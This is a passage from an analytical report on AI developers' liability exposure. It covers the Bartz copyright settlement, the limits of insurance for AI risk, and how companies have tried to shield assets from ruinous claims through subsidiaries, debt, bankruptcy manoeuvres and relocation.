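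The settlement is a fairly strong deterrent to piracy. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025) reports that Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, supported it partly for the message it would send to AI companies. The payment of $3,100 per covered book is about 155 times the price of a $20 copy. But a developer deciding whether to pirate a whole library would also count the unregistered books, for which Anthropic paid nothing in the settlement. The total payment comes to $300 per title when spread over about five million distinct titles. At that rate, buying the books is cheaper than pirating them if the developer has more than about a 7% chance of having to pay such a settlement.

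Some authors compared the payment with the price of a licence. One objected that AI companies could settle over mass piracy for less than licensing would have cost, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement* (2026). In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for three years, split evenly between author and publisher. If training requires a licence, $3,100 per book is too low to deter a company from copying without one. But if Alsup was right that a developer needs only a lawfully bought copy, the payment should be compared with the $20 price of that copy.

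The settlement was less than 1% of Anthropic's September 2025 valuation, and a start-up might gladly pay that for the faster start that piracy gives it. But the pirated files may have been worth less to Anthropic than that comparison suggests, since Anthropic says none of the LibGen or PiLiMi data went into a commercial model.

### Is $3,000 per work now the going rate?

Later claimants have sought more than the *Bartz* settlement paid. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic and five other AI companies individually instead of bringing a class action. They complained that the settlement paid only 2% of the statutory maximum. The publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul has also filed its own suit.

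A suit over a few dozen books cannot bankrupt any large developer, so the developer's ability to pay does not limit the settlement amount. But the developer can also afford to lose, so it has little to fear from a trial. If a jury ever awards $150,000 per book against an AI company, it will probably be in a case of this size.

Music publishers filed a larger claim against Anthropic in January 2026, alleging that it had pirated more than 20,000 songs. They are seeking over $3 billion, roughly the maximum of $150,000 per song. At the *Bartz* rate, they would receive about $62 million. They have no obvious reason to accept that rate, because they already sell licences for lyrics and sheet music and can use those prices as evidence of their losses.

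Universal Music settled with the AI music start-up Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its larger competitor Suno in November. The record companies had sought up to $150,000 per recording, which neither start-up could have paid across a large catalogue. The companies did not disclose how much was paid, but the deals included licences for new services trained on authorised music. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they generated, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. The record companies thus gained a share of the start-ups' future income and some control over their products, which they could not have got by forcing the start-ups to close.

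## How much of the loss could insurance cover?

Insurance could pay victims some of what a developer cannot. Trout estimates that no company can get more than about $20 billion of commercial coverage. That would have covered the whole *Bartz* settlement, but would cover only a tenth of the $200 billion that courts might award for 100,000 deaths. AI developers seem to have obtained far less than $20 billion in coverage, and many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

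### How liability insurance is built

A liability insurer agrees to pay damages that its customer owes to other people, and usually the customer's legal costs too. The policy sets limits on what the insurer pays per claim and per year. Suppose the limits are $50 million per claim and $100 million per year, and a developer loses five cases in one year at $40 million each. The insurer pays $100 million and the developer must pay the other $100 million. In many professional policies, legal fees also count towards the limit, so a long defence leaves less for the victims.

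Insurers rarely want to take a very large risk alone, so brokers divide it into layers. Here is an invented example for a developer that wants protection against losses of up to $300 million.

| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The developer |
| Next $40 million | Insurer A |
| Next $100 million | Insurers B and C, half each |
| Next $150 million | Five more insurers, $30 million each |
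| Everything above $300 million | The developer |

If the developer owed $120 million, it would pay $10 million, A would pay $40 million, and B and C would pay $35 million each. If it owed $1.5 billion, it would pay $1.21 billion itself.

Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. B might pay a reinsurer to take 60% of its $50 million share, leaving B with $20 million at risk. Many insurers rely on the same reinsurers, so AI coverage becomes scarce across the market if those reinsurers refuse to back it.

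How much insurance pays can depend on whether losses count as one event or several, which can be hard to determine. After the September 11 attacks, insurers argued for years with the World Trade Center's leaseholder over whether the two planes were one event or two. The property policies paid up to about $3.55 billion per event. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, partly because the policies' wording varied, so the most the leaseholder could collect was about $4.6 billion. A similar question would arise if one faulty model injured 1,000 people. Many liability policies combine related claims into one, so the victims might share a single limit.

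Most professional liability policies cover only claims made during the policy year. After the first lawsuits over a new kind of harm, the insurer can often exclude that harm at the next renewal, before most victims have sued.

Policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law forbids insurers to pay punitive damages or losses caused by the policyholder's wilful act. A finding of wilful copyright infringement raises the maximum award and may also give the insurer grounds to refuse payment, so a developer could face ruinous damages without insurance. However, copyright law also treats reckless infringement as wilful, which the insurance law does not.

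### Why insurers fear correlated losses

An insurer can promise to pay more than it holds because its customers rarely all have losses in the same year. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses will claim each year, and the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million.

Now suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% annual chance that a fault in it will cost each of them $1 million. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs to have $10 billion available in case the fault occurs. Investors have to supply whatever part of that the premiums do not. If they want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the premiums would be as follows.

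| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money the insurer needs ready | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Premium per business | about $10,200 | about $83,000 |

Few businesses would pay $83,000 a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Ordinary software has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against computer outages, estimated that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

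AI could cause larger correlated losses because many businesses rely on the same few models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the risk to terrorism or a pandemic and concludes that no insurer has yet priced it credibly. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, points out that AI can also do damage without an attacker, while working as designed. A model that gives slightly wrong advice could harm customers for months before anyone noticed, whereas a crash is obvious within minutes.

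Insuring the developers directly would not solve the problem, because there are too few of them for an insurer to rely on averages. Suppose an insurer covers five developers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $20 billion loss. Premiums equal to the average annual loss would total $1 billion a year, so a single accident would use up 20 years of premiums.

Insurers are also unsure whether 1% is close to the right number. They have long used nine criteria, known as the Berliner framework, to judge whether they can insure a risk. CSIS, drawing on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, reports that generative AI fails three of them outright. The maximum possible loss is too large, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI.

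Insurers may not get all the missing data even with more experience. Car crashes are public and frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models, but many AI losses are hard to observe, according to an essay published by LawAI, a legal research institute. If a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, the victim and the insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

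### How much coverage developers have found

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon, according to Asianet Newsable. The newspaper's article, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, also cited another person familiar with the policy, who said the amount was much lower. Its sources agreed that the coverage fell far short of the potential losses. OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor, so even $300 million was only 0.5% of that amount.

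The table compares the reported coverage and Trout's upper limit for any company with three sums from earlier in this report: the *Bartz* settlement, the maximum damages in that case, and damages for 100,000 deaths at $2 million each.

| Coverage | Share of $1.5 billion | Share of $72.4 billion | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million (OpenAI, as reported) | 20% | 0.4% | 0.15% |
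| $20 billion (Trout's upper limit) | All of it | 28% | 10% |

Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that "we don't yet have enough capacity for [model] providers". He said insurers could not afford to pay if an AI provider's mistake turned into a systemic, correlated loss.

The insurance industry has much more than $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion of capital beyond what they expect to pay in claims, but that money also has to back every home, car and business they cover. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers around $100 billion in today's money, spread over more than a million claims. They could bear it partly because each had limited how much it covered in any one area. Insurers also limit how much they cover for any one company, so that they can bear a large loss there too.

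S&P Global expects insurers to lack the capacity to fully cover even some physical property, namely the largest data centres, which are worth $20 billion to $30 billion each. Insurers can inspect a building and consult long records of fires and storms. They have neither advantage when covering liability for an AI model, so they will probably commit less to it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus (its *S-1*) on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. The company warned that a severe AI incident could cause harm that one insurer, or even the whole industry, lacked the capacity or expertise to cover, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic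 AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

Companies describe many remote risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over risks they leave out. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it.

Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). This matters because the settlement was small compared with the possible claims. Sellers also reports that the company is paying more for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers lawsuits against a company's managers personally.

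Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that it has given customers indemnities with no upper limit. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. For example, a developer might promise to pay if a copyright owner sues a customer over text that the developer's model generated. Without a cap, correlated losses among customers can add up to one very large loss for the developer. If 5,000 customers each faced a $2 million claim of this kind, the developer would owe $10 billion, even if no one had sued it directly.

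AI companies often cap what their customers can claim for other kinds of loss. According to CSIS, the business using the AI system then bears the remaining risk, which it may pass on to consumers.

### Insurers add AI exclusions

Most businesses' insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it. Insurers and their customers generally agree that these policies cover AI, so insurers may have to pay for losses they didn't account for when setting premiums. American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 137% in 2024–25, according to figures from Testudo Global, an AI insurance specialist, cited by CSIS.

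Insurers began writing exclusions for AI in 2025. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' policies that would remove coverage for claims arising from almost any use or development of AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes only coverage for defamation and similar wrongs.

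More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Insurers can use an approved exclusion but don't have to, so the effect will become clear only as businesses renew their policies.

These exclusions mostly concern companies that use AI, but they can also increase a developer's exposure. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice and a patient dies. If the clinic's policy excludes AI, the clinic may be unable to pay the family, which gives them more reason to sue the company that built the model. A clinic without coverage also has more reason to demand an indemnity before it buys a chatbot.

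CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI deployment in the United States, because many businesses treat activities they can't insure as prohibited. Its example is the 2012 sanctions that cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply.

The comparison works for a hospital or bank whose customers insist on proof of insurance, but much less well for the leading AI developers. Nobody requires them to insure against catastrophic harm, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models even though their insurance covers far less than they could lose.

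A small market for AI-specific insurance is growing. The British insurer CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven types of policy in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Beazley's underwriters ask companies how they manage AI before agreeing to cover them. According to CSIS, these new products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a business whose chatbot misquotes a price, but $50 million is only about 3% of the *Bartz* settlement.

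### Insuring oneself

A company that cannot buy enough insurance can set money aside for its own losses, sometimes through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The company pays premiums to the captive, which invests them and pays claims. A captive can also buy reinsurance directly, which may bring in some outside money. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed forming a captive, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

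Without reinsurance, a captive insurer does not increase the total that victims could collect. If a developer with $10 billion moves $2 billion into a captive, the two companies still have $10 billion between them. The captive may help victims by keeping the developer from spending the $2 billion, but the developer decides what the captive covers and how much it holds.

A rich developer's self-insurance can nevertheless cover more than the market would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, more than six times Trout's limit for commercial insurance. But much of that money is meant for computing and other costs, and nothing obliges the company to keep it for victims, whereas an insurer that has sold a $20 billion policy must hold capital against it.

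### When insurance makes a company safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by charging careless customers more, making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those who don't take certain precautions. For an AI developer, these precautions might include outside testing before each release and strong protection against theft of the model. Insurers can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

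Insurers have done this well before. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still shape American building rules. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Trout also cites the critics' examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

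Whether insurance improves on ordinary liability depends on how careful the company would be without it. Suppose an AI accident would cost $15 billion, and a $50 million precaution would cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The table shows how much the precaution would save each of two developers under strict liability, and whether each would take it.

| Developer | No insurance | Full coverage, insurer cannot check the precaution | Full coverage, insurer checks and cuts the premium |
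|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $60 billion | $150 million: yes | Nothing: no | $150 million: yes |
| Worth $1 billion | $10 million: no | Nothing: no | $150 million: yes |

The rich developer would have taken the precaution anyway, so insurance cannot make it safer and could make it less safe. Insurance does make the poor developer safer, but only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. But the poor developer has little reason to buy the policy voluntarily, as Shavell's model predicts.

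Trout similarly expects insurance to improve on the uninsured outcome (a "net regulatory effect", in his terms) only where something already makes companies too careless. Companies may be too careless because they are judgment-proof, are competing for market share, have overconfident founders or hope for a government bailout. He sees more potential for improvement in catastrophes that injure strangers than in ordinary product accidents.

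An insurer may also have a reason to fund precautions that benefit several companies at once. An essay published by LawAI gives the example of fire-resistant houses, which also protect the neighbours. A company that insures the whole street would count that wider benefit, which a single homeowner ignores. Suppose a $50 million study would save each of five AI developers $15 million in expected losses. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $75 million.

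### Cyber insurance priced risk without reducing it much

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is the closest recent test. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) to argue that insurers are unlikely to make AI safe. CSIS reaches a similar conclusion about the cyber insurance market, which took about 20 years to mature. Insurers never built a system for verifying customers' security, so they could price the risk but not make customers reduce it.

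One obstacle was a lack of information about which safeguards worked. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report after a breach, or kept the findings from insurers, because plaintiffs might use them in court. Fear of liability therefore left insurers with less evidence about how to prevent later breaches.

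Insurers also relied heavily on questionnaires. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack on the company. International Control Services had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but Travelers alleged that it protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The threat of cancellation encourages honest answers, but when a liability insurer cancels a policy, injured people can lose the money meant to compensate them.

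Cyber insurers have had some success in improving security. After ransomware losses surged around 2020, they raised prices sharply, and many refused to cover businesses without multi-factor authentication. CSIS credits insurers' requirements with determining what corporate security looked like in practice, which fits poorly with its claim that insurers failed to curb risk. Perhaps insurers got companies to adopt some well-known precautions but didn't check closely whether they had done so properly.

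Requiring precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, would be less useful for advanced AI because researchers still disagree about which precautions work. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to audit companies' safety practices. The audits seem more promising for catastrophic risk, since a database can only record accidents that have already happened and been traced to AI.

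AI insurers would have one large advantage. There are few leading developers, so insurers could afford to inspect each one closely. A cyber insurer that charges a small business $10,000 cannot spend $50,000 inspecting it. If an AI developer paid $200 million a year for $20 billion of coverage, a $5 million inspection would use 2.5% of the premium.

### Trout's proposal and its limits

Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer to cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single insurer could afford to build expertise and would not have to relax its standards to compete for customers. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care about the others' safety, since it would help pay for their accidents.

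Trout would bar pure captives, which insure only their owners, from satisfying an insurance requirement, because a developer would then be paying itself and judging its own precautions. He also thinks clear rules about who is liable would help by making losses easier to price. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government makes this insurance compulsory.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which CSIS lists among the early AI insurance specialists and which could therefore gain from more demand for AI insurance. The company did not fund the paper, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

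If a single insurer covered every developer and misjudged a danger, they might all neglect the same precaution. A mutual might also be lenient with developers if they all wanted to release models faster. CSIS raises a broader concern about letting private companies set public safety standards, since nobody elects them and they need only consider their own losses.

An insurer's losses are limited too. The earlier precaution costs $2 billion and halves a 1% chance of a $1,000 billion disaster. Under strict liability, it reduces the expected losses of a developer with $60 billion by $300 million. If an insurer has sold the developer $20 billion of coverage, the precaution reduces the insurer's expected losses by another $100 million. The policy does not make the developer less careful about this disaster, because the developer would still lose everything. But together, the two companies would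 gain only $400 million from spending $2 billion.

The developer would need about $340 billion of coverage to make the precaution worthwhile, which is 17 times the maximum Trout thinks the market can supply. An insurer with a $20 billion limit also has no financial reason to reduce the damage from a disaster from $1,000 billion to $100 billion. It would put more effort into preventing accidents that cost a few billion dollars, and this effort might also make the largest disasters less likely if the same precautions guard against both.

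## Do companies answer ruinous liability with shell entities, secrecy or relocation?

A company that cannot insure against a ruinous claim can try to put its assets out of the claimants' reach. Companies in other industries have done this with subsidiaries, secured loans and bankruptcy filings. One file-sharing service passed to a company in Vanuatu while record companies were suing it. Courts have stopped many of these attempts, sometimes only after years. There is some evidence that AI developers have kept quiet about their training data for legal reasons, but very little that they have set up shell companies or moved abroad to avoid liability.

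### Putting the danger in a subsidiary

A shell entity is a separate company with few assets that takes on a risky activity so that claims don't reach its owner. This can work because limited liability protects parent companies as well as individual shareholders. Suppose a developer worth $60 billion sells a product with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. A precaution that halves the risk saves the developer $100 million on average. If a subsidiary with only $500 million sells the product instead, and victims cannot collect from the parent, the same precaution saves just $2.5 million on average.

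An outside contractor can serve the same purpose. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) gives the example of Allied Chemical, which in 1973 handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company owned and run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the small company $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth only $32, and it never paid. Allied was still liable for its own pollution of the river. A federal judge fined it $13.2 million, then cut the fine to $5 million after Allied gave $8 million to an environmental fund.

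One way courts can hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debts is to "pierce the corporate veil", which means making a company's owners pay what it owes. Courts usually do this only if the owners abused the corporate form, for example by committing fraud or treating the company's money as their own. Appointing a subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are normal for a parent and don't count as abuse.

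A parent company is also liable for its own conduct. If the parent trained a model and decided how to test it, victims can sue the parent for negligence even if a subsidiary sold the product.

Courts can also undo a fraudulent transfer, in which a company gives away assets to keep them from creditors, or sells them for less than they are worth when it cannot pay its debts. The oil company Kerr-McGee separated its valuable oil and gas business from a chemical business with decades of pollution claims, which it finished spinning off as Tronox in 2006. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009, and in 2013 a judge ruled that the separation had been a fraudulent transfer. Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, paid $5.15 billion to settle.

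### Borrowing so that lenders come first

A company can also shelter assets without creating another company. If it borrows against its property and pays the money to its owners, the lender will be repaid before any future victims. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm can borrow $8 billion against those assets and pay it out as a dividend.

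| | No debt | $8 billion of secured debt |
|---|---|---|
| What victims collect after an accident | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Owners' average loss from accidents | $200 million | $40 million |
| Value to the owners of halving the risk | $100 million | $20 million |

The lender gets its money back whether or not there is an accident, so it has no reason to charge more for the risk. The owners' gain of $160 million comes entirely from the victims.

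In Che and Spier's model of this strategy, a company that raises a given amount of money takes more care if it uses secured debt than if it uses unsecured debt or sells shares to outsiders. An unsecured lender would lose money in an accident, so it would charge higher interest. The owner would then keep less of the profit in years without an accident, and so would have less to gain from preventing one. But the owner borrows too much, because each extra dollar of secured debt takes a dollar away from the victims.

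The law also limits this strategy. Creditors may be able to recover a large dividend if it left the company with too little money to cover foreseeable claims.

### Moving the claims into a new company

Johnson & Johnson tried a more elaborate method after tens of thousands of people sued it, alleging that its talc powder had given them cancer. Lawyers call it the Texas two-step because it uses a Texas law that lets one company divide into two (Bracewell, 2023).

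1. In October 2021 the company's consumer subsidiary split in two. One new company took nearly all the talc liabilities, and the other took the operating business, according to McDermott's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Bankruptcy Case for Lack of Good Faith*.
2. Two days later the company with the liabilities, LTL Management, filed for bankruptcy, which paused the lawsuits against it.
3. LTL planned to pay all the claimants from a single fund, in return for an end to talc claims against Johnson & Johnson too.

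Johnson & Johnson promised LTL up to $61.5 billion in funding because, without it, LTL could not have paid anyone and the split would have looked like a fraudulent transfer. The promise defeated the plan because it meant LTL was not in financial distress. The Third Circuit unanimously dismissed the bankruptcy on that ground in January 2023, affecting more than 40,000 lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Bankruptcy Ruling Knocks Money Deal in 'Texas Two-Step'* (2023). The court called the funding agreement "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract", as Reorg (2023) reported.

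The court also warned that LTL could not solve the problem by giving up the funding, because creditors could probably get that decision reversed, according to World Law Group's *United States*. A company that tries the two-step therefore has to give the new entity enough money to avoid a fraudulent transfer claim, but not so much that the entity doesn't need bankruptcy. *2 Takeaways From 3rd Circ.'s J&J Bankruptcy Ruling* (Hesse, Robertson and Bell, 2023) points out that the judges did not disapprove of the split itself.

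Johnson & Johnson tried twice more to resolve the claims through a subsidiary's bankruptcy. A judge dismissed LTL's second bankruptcy in July 2023, and in 2025 another judge rejected a $9 billion plan from a new subsidiary, Red River Talc. In July 2026 the company agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer claims if at least 95% of the claimants take part (Chapman, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight*). The sum may be low because the plaintiffs' evidence had weakened. A week before the agreement, a federal judge had ordered them to show why their claims should survive when their witnesses could not directly link the talc to cancer.

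Johnson & Johnson could have paid all of these sums, so it was never judgment-proof. It wanted to cap the cost and end the lawsuits all at once. Its attempts delayed many claimants by years but did not free the company from paying.

The Supreme Court made the method less useful in 2024. The Sackler family had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, in the decade or so before it went bankrupt. They were not bankrupt, but they offered up to $6 billion if the bankruptcy court would end the opioid lawsuits against them, including those of victims who objected. The Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law does not allow this without the victims' consent. In November 2025 a judge approved a new plan in which the family pays up to $7 billion and anyone who refuses the deal can still sue.

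A parent company that uses the two-step is in much the same position as the Sacklers, since it wants protection without filing for bankruptcy itself. Congress has made an exception for asbestos claims but not for claims against AI developers.

### Evidence from factories and oil tankers

These cases show that some companies have tried to shelter assets, but not that liability generally makes companies do so. The best-known attempt to measure the effect is by Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who studied small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when employers' potential liability for work-related diseases rose sharply. They rated each industry's danger by how often its workers were exposed to known or suspected carcinogens. More small firms entered the more dangerous industries, and Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of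 small corporations in the United States by about 20%.

Their explanation was that large companies handed dangerous work to small ones, which may have closed by the time cancer appears, since it can take decades. But their data showed only how many new firms there were, not whether work had moved from one company to another. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) suggest that small firms might enter a dangerous industry even if no large company handed over any work, because a small firm that can't pay for all the harm it may cause has lower costs than a rich competitor. They think both explanations could be right, since another study of the same data found that companies in hazardous industries were doing fewer stages of production themselves.

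*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Alberini and Austin, compares chemical spills from 1987 to 1995 in American states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up waste sites and in states that used negligence. In the strict liability states, a 1% increase in the number of small factories was associated with about 1.24% more spill injuries, while the number of large factories made no difference. In the negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large factories. These results are consistent with strict liability pushing dangerous work into small firms. However, the data were state totals, and another version of the paper says that the number of small firms has not necessarily grown.

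Oil shipping provides evidence on both sides. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, Congress and several states greatly increased liability for spills, and many people expected the big oil companies to leave shipping to small operators. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and bear the risk of a spill, for at least ten cents a barrel. Van 't Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 45.5% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1991, up from 29.6% in 1980, though much of that rise could have come before the new laws.

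Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite trend in shipments of crude oil between American ports. The major oil companies carried 28.8% of it themselves in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and about 67% by the mid-1990s. Congress passed the law only in August 1990, so something else may have contributed to that year's jump. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a shift to small operators.

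Brooks explains the change with a model in which an accident costs 1,000 and a contractor has only 500, so the contractor takes less care than the oil company would. A court may make the oil company pay whatever the contractor can't, and hiring the contractor is more profitable as long as the chance of that is below 70%. If the accident costs 2,000, the threshold falls to about 57%, because the unpaid part is much larger. Greater liability can therefore make a shell less attractive if courts are fairly likely to make the company behind it pay.

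*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that corporate boundaries affect safety. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company has to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's polluted site only if the parent operated the site itself or a court pierces the corporate veil. The decision gave parents new protection in regions where appeals courts had held them liable more readily, and changed little where courts already used a narrow rule.

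Akey and Appel compared factories in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling, using data on 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. Where parents gained protection, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5–9% relative to the other regions over the next five years. Factories there also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to limit pollution, while their output did not change. The effect came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries and from parents close to financial distress or with existing environmental liabilities. This fits the theory that companies take less care when they would not bear the full cost of an accident.

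The companies in this study already had their subsidiaries, so the study can't show whether liability leads companies to create them. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a newer study of chemical companies, in which each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The association may arise only because companies with dirtier businesses have more layers.

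### What file-sharing services did after Napster

Companies have also faced copyright damages they could never pay. Napster, which let people copy songs from each other's computers, lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2001. It shut down its service that year and filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

Record companies and music publishers then sued two of Napster's funders in 2003, the German media company Bertelsmann, which had lent Napster more than $80 million, and the venture capital firm Hummer Winblad. One suit sought $17 billion. To get around limited liability, the plaintiffs argued that the funders had helped to run Napster, and a judge let the claims continue. Bertelsmann eventually paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements. Under this precedent, investors who direct an AI company's decisions about copying might be liable, but those who only supply money face little risk.

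Napster was liable for its users' copying because it kept a central index of songs, which gave it knowledge of the copying and control over it. Successors such as Grokster and Kazaa redesigned the product without a central index, so their operators could say they didn't know what users were copying. This defense worked in the lower courts until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled in *MGM v. Grokster* that a company is liable if it promotes its software as a tool for infringement.

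Kazaa also moved. In January 2002 its Dutch owner sold it to Sharman Networks, a new Vanuatu company with managers in Sydney. A year later, a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled that Sharman had to answer the lawsuit there because so many Californians used Kazaa. An Australian court ruled against Sharman in 2005, and in 2006 Kazaa's owners agreed to pay more than $100 million.

Moving offshore gave the file-sharing service Kazaa about four more years. Kazaa was easy to move because a few programmers had written the software and users supplied the computers and the songs.

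### Datasets that someone else collected

AI companies often train on data that non-profit groups or volunteers gathered. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published a list of links to more than five billion captioned images. Stability AI, which had paid for some of LAION's computing, used parts of the list to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The writer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "AI data laundering". Books3, the collection of pirated books that Anthropic downloaded, came from an independent programmer, and the research group EleutherAI distributed it in a larger dataset.

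Under American law, a company that downloads a dataset collected by someone else needs its own defence against copyright claims, because it makes its own copies. The company would be shielded if copyright owners could sue only the collector, since most collectors have little money and some can rely on exceptions for research. A Hamburg court accepted such an exception for LAION in 2024. LAION supplied only links, so anyone training on the images had to download them. Getty Images and a group of artists sued Stability AI directly, and the claims in *Bartz* were over Anthropic's own downloads.

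A free dataset saves a company time and money whatever the law is. Those savings probably explain the practice better than a plan to avoid liability does.

### Character.AI and Google

In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of the chatbot company Character.AI, and hired its two founders and some of its staff. Character.AI kept its app and the responsibility for it. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection that March, and Amazon with Adept in June.

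A company that merges with another normally takes on its liabilities, but a company that only licenses another's technology does not. A licensing deal can also leave victims with less to collect, because much of the payment may go to the small company's investors. Suppose a start-up receives $2.5 billion for licensing its technology, pays $2.4 billion of that to its investors and later owes $1 billion for injuries. Victims could collect only what remains, unless a court made the investors return the money.

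The Character.AI deal did not keep Google out of court. In October 2024 the mother of the 14-year-old who had died in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that Google had helped develop the technology and knew of its dangers. The judge let most of the claims against Google go ahead too. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle that case and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know how much of the money came from Google.

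There is no public evidence that Google structured the deal to avoid these claims, which the families filed afterward. Most commentators thought Google wanted to avoid a merger review by competition authorities. The founders had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there, and one of them later said that large companies thought such products were too risky for their brands. Google left a risky product to a small company, much as Ringleb and Wiggins would predict, but the known reason was concern for its reputation.

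### Developing AI abroad

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that strict enough rules in one country could push AI development into others. Foreign developers would still be liable for injuries they caused in the first country, but victims might be unable to collect from developers with few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. The United States has no such treaty in force, and many countries refuse to enforce punitive damages.

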